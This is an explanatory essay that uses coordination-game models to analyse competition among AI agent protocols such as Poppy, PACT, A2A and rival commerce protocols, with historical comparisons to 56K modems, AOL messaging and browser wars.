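A firm can get an extra payoff when its preferred protocol is adopted. If it has many existing customers, it avoids the cost of moving them to something new. If it has already built the technology, it can start selling while its rivals catch up, and if it owns patents, it can collect licence fees. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects the profit in agent protocols to go to whoever helps agents find businesses, sets the default permissions or sees what passes between agents and businesses. If so, firms can have reason to compete over a protocol even when it is free to adopt. But this is a consultant's forecast, and outsiders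 can't tell how large the extra payoff is for any real protocol.

### Which protocols compete

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and agents need several kinds. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), from the independent tracking site poppy.md, compares seven protocols as they stood on October 11, 2026.

| Protocol | Backers | Launched | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic | November 2024 | How an AI application calls tools and data |
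| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google, now a Linux Foundation project | April 2025 | How two agents talk to each other |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | September 2025 | Checkout and payment inside an agent |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa and Cloudflare | October 2025 | Proof of an agent's identity |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, with Shopify and retailers | January 2026 | Shopping, from discovery to after-sale service |
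| Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) | Sierra and Meta | October 6, 2026 | Sign-in and the customer's consent |
| Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT) | Decagon and Instinct | October 6, 2026 | Agent identity and the customer's authority |

Most pairs of protocols in this table can be used together. An agent can look up a price through MCP and then discuss it with another company's agent through A2A, so a firm that adopts one has no less reason to adopt the other. MCP and A2A are therefore a poor fit for conventions A and B in the model, which are incompatible. *AI Protocols* (2025), a draft written with work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in mind, fits both protocols into a single framework.

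The two commerce protocols are closer to the running example. Both cover checkout, but an agent that supports only OpenAI and Stripe's protocol can't use it to buy from a shop that supports only Google's. OpenAI and Google both gain if agents can buy from more shops, and each has reasons to prefer its own design. The protocols overlap only partly, since Google's also covers finding products and what happens after the sale.

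Poppy and PACT overlap more, because both address whether a customer has authorised an agent to act on an account and how far that authority goes. A business that checks permission using one protocol can't recognise permission that an agent presents using the other.

It is harder to tell whether Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol competes with Poppy or complements it. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, calls it a rival and notes that Stripe and Shopify had joined both. poppy.md mostly describes the two as layers, with Visa's protocol identifying the agent and Poppy establishing which customer sent it and what it may do. Visa joined Poppy as a design partner three days after the launch, which fits the layered description better, although a firm might also join a rival that was gaining ground.

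These boundaries can move. Farrell and Simcoe observe that firms like to standardise the parts that complement their own products and keep control of the parts where they have an advantage. Poppy's first draft left payments for later, and version 1.0 added support for industry-specific extensions, including a commerce extension that Shopify helped to write. If Poppy also adds payments, it could begin to compete with the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Stripe, which is a partner in Poppy and co-created the Agentic Commerce Protocol, would have some say in how much the two competed.

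### Poppy and PACT

Sierra and Decagon both make customer-service agents for businesses, and they announced their protocols on the same day. Under Poppy, a business publishes a file at a fixed address on its website. A customer's agent reads the file to learn how to connect and what it can do before and after the customer signs in. An airline could let any agent search for flights, show bookings only to agents whose customers have signed in, and require the customer's approval before a purchase.

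The rivalry seems to have been short. By October 11, poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) listed Decagon as a member of Poppy's working group, and the site's comparison page described PACT as an input to that group, "at least on paper". Instinct, PACT's other backer, had been one of Poppy's launch partners.

If Decagon gave way, the game offers a simple explanation. PACT was five days old and probably had few users, so Decagon had little to lose by joining the other side. In the running example, a firm that gives way raises its payoff from 0 to 2. A firm that joins a working group may get more than 2, because it can bring part of its own design with it.

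*Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) describes a similar conflict over 56K modems. In early 1997, US Robotics released modems using a standard called X2, while Rockwell, Motorola and Lucent backed one called K56Flex. A customer whose modem didn't match the internet provider's equipment got the old speed of 33K at best. By October, just over half of providers had upgraded, but none of the largest had. The following February, the International Telecommunication Union announced agreement on a standard that combined the two, and sales were strong after the standard's formal approval in September.

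US Robotics appeared to be ahead when it accepted the compromise. According to an explanation Simcoe and Watson take from earlier research, it never expected to win outright. Its early lead persuaded Rockwell and the others to include much of its technology in the joint standard, so it no longer had to sell modems based mainly on Rockwell's technology. A firm can therefore gain by launching a protocol it expects to give up. Whether Decagon gains this way depends on how much of PACT the working group adopts.

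An earlier example comes from protocols for conversation between agents. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which is unrelated to OpenAI and Stripe's protocol, did much the same job as A2A. In 2025 its developers merged it into A2A under the Linux Foundation. The merger may have been easier because neither company owns the foundation, so IBM was not adopting a standard that Google alone controlled.

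### What adoption figures measure

*Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Sierra announced version 1.0 of Poppy on November 13. The protocol had gained more than 100 design partners in under six weeks, and Sierra said that every Shopify store published a Poppy file automatically. Muse, Meta's personal agent, looked for a Poppy file first on every site it visited.

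Sierra's list of businesses already using Poppy was much shorter, with three names. Customers of the banking service Mercury could check balances and request transfers through their agents, and Turkish Airlines customers could look up flights and bookings. The third business, the lender Synchrony, was still exploring possible uses.

Park also looked at the files themselves and found that on November 17, three Shopify stores and Mercury still had files that followed version 0.4, which is incompatible with version 1.0. An agent built only for version 1.0 couldn't use them. Everyone involved backed the same protocol and nobody gained from the mismatch, so this was a failure of pure coordination between firms at different stages of an upgrade.

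Companies on partner lists also differ in how much they support a protocol. OpenAI joined Poppy as a design partner while sponsoring its own commerce protocol, whereas Shopify's automatic files give agents something to connect to. A firm choosing a protocol learns more from the files, because a company can easily join several lists. Even with a shared protocol, two models can misunderstand each other by reading the same arbitrary signal in opposite ways.

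### When a protocol is worth having alone

A payoff of 0 for a mismatch is reasonable when two agents are passing a single job between them. It is usually too low for a company, because a shop that supports only Google's commerce protocol can still sell to customers whose agents use that protocol and to people who visit its website themselves. Let s be each firm's standalone value, which is its payoff when both firms keep their own protocols. If each firm adopts only the other's protocol, both still get 0.

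| | Column follows A | Column follows B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row follows A** | 3, 2 | s, s |
| **Row follows B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

While s is below 2, both matches are still equilibria. If Row is certain to follow A, Column gets 2 by joining and only s by keeping its own protocol. In the mixed equilibrium, Row is now indifferent when Column follows A with probability (2 − s)/(5 − s), so each firm keeps its own protocol with probability 3/(5 − s) and expects a payoff of 6/(5 − s).

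Once s is above 2, holding out is better for each firm whatever the other does. Keeping separate protocols is then the only equilibrium.

| Standalone value | Each keeps its own protocol | They match | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 48% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 75% | 38% | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 86% | 24% | 1.71 |
| 1.9 | 97% | 6% | 1.94 |
| 2.3 | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |
| 2.7 | 100% | 0% | 2.70 |

When s is below 2, the table shows the mixed equilibrium. Better products make mismatches more common but less harmful. Simcoe and Watson's model has this form, and with payoffs of 3 and 2 for a match, it corresponds to the row where s is 1.

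If s is between 2 and 2.5, both firms would gain from agreeing to follow a fair coin, but the firm that lost the toss would have a reason to break the agreement. Suppose s is 2.3. The agreement is worth an average of 2.5 to each firm, but the loser would get 2 by complying and 2.3 by going back to its own protocol. The loser had no such incentive when a mismatch was worth nothing, but here the firms need a contract, or a long relationship in which a firm that broke the agreement would lose more later than it gained today.

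Side payments have the same problem. If the firms match on A, any payment from Row to Column between 0.3 and 0.7 leaves both with more than 2.3. But if Row pays in advance, Column would do better to take the money and keep using B, and if Column adopts A first, Row could refuse to pay.

Above 2.5, the firms earn more in total by keeping separate protocols, so incompatibility is not a coordination failure between them, though it may still be a nuisance to everyone else. An outsider who sees two companies do this can't tell which of these cases applies without some idea of what each earns alone.

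### Supporting both

A firm can also support the rival protocol alongside its own, which economists call multi-homing. If Row supports both A and B at a cost of k, it matches whatever Column does, getting 3 − k if Column uses A and 2 − k if Column uses B. When k is below 0.8, even the lower of these payoffs is more than the 1.2 Row expects in the mixed equilibrium of the original game.

If Row knew that Column would never switch from B, it would do better to drop A and adopt B for the full 2. Supporting both costs k but protects Row if it is wrong about Column. This protection is less attractive when the standalone value s is higher. If s is 1, Row's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is 1.5, and supporting both improves on it only if k is below 0.5.

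Each firm would still prefer that the other do the work of supporting both protocols. Suppose k is 0.5, a mismatch again gives each firm a payoff of zero, and the firms flip a fair coin to choose between A and B if they both support both protocols.

| | Column supports only B | Column supports both |
|---|---|---|
| **Row supports only A** | 0, 0 | 3, 1.5 |
| **Row supports both** | 1.5, 3 | 2, 2 |

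This game is chicken again. If one firm is sure to support both protocols, the other gains by supporting only its own. In the equilibrium where they randomise, each firm supports both protocols 60 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.8. They fail to connect 16 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when neither can support both.

In effect, the firms are now deciding who pays for compatibility rather than whose protocol to use. If Row supports both protocols, Column gets 3 and Row gets 1.5. Column would have to pay Row 0.75 to leave each with 2.25. This payment is more than the 0.5 Row spent on supporting both, because Row also gave up using its own favourite. If one firm can add the other's protocol at a lower cost, the two have more to share when that firm does so.

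Writing the code for an agent protocol may take little work. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) announced complete software kits for Poppy in two programming languages on October 12, three days after Sierra published the first draft. Businesses can also install instructions that let coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex implement the protocol in stages, with a separate tool to check the result.

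But the work has to be repeated as protocols change. Charles's kits followed version 0.1, and five weeks later the current version was 1.0. A business also has to decide which agents to trust and who is liable when one makes a mistake, and it has to decide again if it adds a second protocol with different rules.

A platform can do much of this work once for many businesses. Shopify's merchants did not each have to write a Poppy file, and a firm in Shopify's position could similarly offer its merchants a translator between rival commerce protocols. Neither OpenAI nor Google would then need to concede, although both might be less happy if shops no longer had to choose.

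Translators also depend on access to the networks they connect. In the late 1990s, instant-messaging services couldn't exchange messages with one another, so programs such as Trillian connected to several at once. Users no longer had to run a separate program for each service, but they still needed an account on each one. Simcoe and Watson recount that AOL, which had the largest service, blocked rivals' first attempts to connect without permission, even though it had published its protocol.

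### When one side doesn't want to match

AOL's behaviour doesn't fit the battle of the sexes, because AOL apparently preferred a mismatch. A company with many users may prefer to stay incompatible, because compatibility would let its customers leave without losing touch with one another. Simcoe and Watson call it a contested fork when one company tries to connect and the other makes changes to keep it out. If the second company cares more about staying apart than about which technology it uses, no pair of definite choices is stable, as in matching pennies.

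Shopify opened its stores to purchases by Meta's Muse AI in September 2026, while Amazon blocked Muse from its retail site (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). The Personal Agent Protocol website describes a wider contest in which companies are working harder to detect agents and agents are working harder to avoid detection. Amazon was not among Poppy's announced partners as of October 11.

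Amazon doesn't necessarily want incompatibility for its own sake. It may object to Muse in particular, or to agents that act with a customer's full powers, and could accept a narrower kind of access. Simcoe and Watson suggest a better test of that motive, which is whether a firm changes technology each time its rival achieves compatibility, and blocking one agent doesn't meet it.

The distinction matters because a coin toss, a shared message or a translator could help two firms that both want to connect, but in a contested fork the reluctant firm would reject all three. Something has to change what that firm gains from refusing. For AOL, part of that change came from the US Federal Communications Commission. As a condition of AOL's merger with Time Warner in 2001, the commission required it to open its directory of available users to rivals before offering video and other advanced messaging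 services. Newer ways of sending messages later left AOL with less to protect.

Poppy may have a smaller effect on the payoffs. A company that must now either block an agent or let it do everything the customer can do could instead give the agent access to only part of its site. This should attract companies that mainly worry about control. Companies that fear losing their customers to someone else's agent would have less reason to join, even if they could set detailed permissions.

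### Later entrants and bystanders

The two-player game leaves out firms that arrive after others have chosen. If a newcomer deals with existing firms at random, its thresholds are the same as for an agent unsure of its partner. A newcomer with Row's preferences joins A if more than 40 percent of firms use it, and one with Column's preferences joins only if more than 60 percent do.

When A's share is between 40 and 60 percent, each newcomer chooses the protocol it prefers. Above 60 percent, all newcomers join A, including those that would have preferred B, and A's lead grows without further persuasion. Below 40 percent, the same happens for B. This gives sponsors a good reason to sign up partners early, before there is much for them to use. An early advantage could also decide the outcome even if the other protocol were slightly better.

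Economists disagree about how often an inferior standard wins because it came first. Farrell and Simcoe describe the argument over the QWERTY keyboard, which some economists cite as an example. Others reject the evidence and argue that markets usually find the best technology when the gain from switching exceeds the cost. The dispute is hard to settle because good and bad technologies don't get early leads at random.

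Dual support weakens the effect. A newcomer that can add the smaller protocol with little extra work doesn't have to join only the larger one, so the market may never settle on a single protocol. Stripe and Shopify take part in several projects, which suggests that large intermediaries are already hedging in this way.

Firms also choose without counting the costs that fall on others. If each earns 2.7 by keeping its own protocol, they earn 5.4 together, compared with 5 if they match. If the mismatch costs shops and customers more than 0.4 in total, a common protocol would be better overall, but neither firm has a reason to switch.

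Incompatibility caused such problems in the browser market of the 1990s. Netscape and Microsoft each added features that the other's browser didn't support, so developers wrote separate versions of websites for each. Simcoe and Watson report that this also increased the load on servers and slowed page downloads. Today, a customer whose agent and bank share no protocol may have to give the agent a password, which lets it do far more than the task requires.

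### Splintering or experiment

Simcoe and Watson's model of splintering supports the view that seven protocols in two years is wasteful. In their model, unlike in the two-player game, firms can keep using incompatible technologies indefinitely without anyone randomising or making a mistake. Suppose three firms each earn 1 from their own technology and a further 2 only if all three use the same one. If each keeps its own, a firm that switches alone loses the 1 and gains nothing, because the third firm still doesn't match.

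They can escape only by moving together. Early American car makers ordered wheels, axles and springs to their own specifications, which left suppliers making many versions of the same part. The industry reduced the variety through a joint body, the Society of Automotive Engineers. But the model depends on partial agreement being worthless. If matching one other firm brought the benefit of 2, any firm would gain by switching alone.

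There are some signs that agent protocols are being developed without coordination. In April 2026, *PACT* (Valverde, 2026) proposed a way to delegate authority to agents while protecting privacy. In July, another *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposed a system of contracts between agents that links payment to proof of completed work. Decagon's PACT, which came in October, is separate from both. Charles abbreviates the Personal Agent Protocol to PAP, but *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) had used those initials in June. The proposals by Valverde, Sharma and Baur are Internet-Drafts, which any individual can submit, so they show that people are working separately on related problems but are weak evidence of what companies will adopt.

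The case for variety is that nobody yet knows which design is best. Suppose one protocol would give the two firms 5 in total per period and the other would give them 6, but neither firm knows which is which. If they both adopt one at random immediately, they expect 5.5 per period. If they use different protocols for one period, earning 1 each, and then both adopt the better one, they lose 3.5 at first and gain 0.5 in every later period. They recover the loss after seven further periods. If each firm earned 2 while they used different protocols, they would recover the loss after three.

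A trial in which firms use different protocols works only if it reveals which protocol is better and the firms using the other one then switch. Switching gets harder as the installed base grows, so by the time the trial reveals the weaker protocol, it may be too late for anyone to abandon it.

Firms can also learn without rival protocols. Poppy's partners tested drafts on real websites and agents for five weeks, and Sierra put the resulting corrections into version 1.0. But such tests improve one design and are less likely to reveal that a different one would have been better. Negotiation in a standards body, which Farrell and Saloner found slower than markets but more likely to produce coordination, has the same limitation if it begins before anyone has tried the alternatives.

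Some competing technologies suit different purposes. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Bluetooth, which its designers intended for home networks. It lost that market to Wi-Fi but became common in headsets and keyboards. Image formats have multiplied without much harm because they make different trade-offs between quality and file size.

For Poppy and PACT, the variety seems to have done little harm, since the two sides began working together within days. The commerce protocols are harder to judge. Their sponsors are larger, both protocols had been in the market for months by late 2026, and each sponsor can promote its design through its own agent. If shops come to use Google's protocol for finding products and OpenAI and Stripe's for payment, the two will become complements. If shops need both to complete the same kind of purchase, they will incur k because their suppliers disagree.
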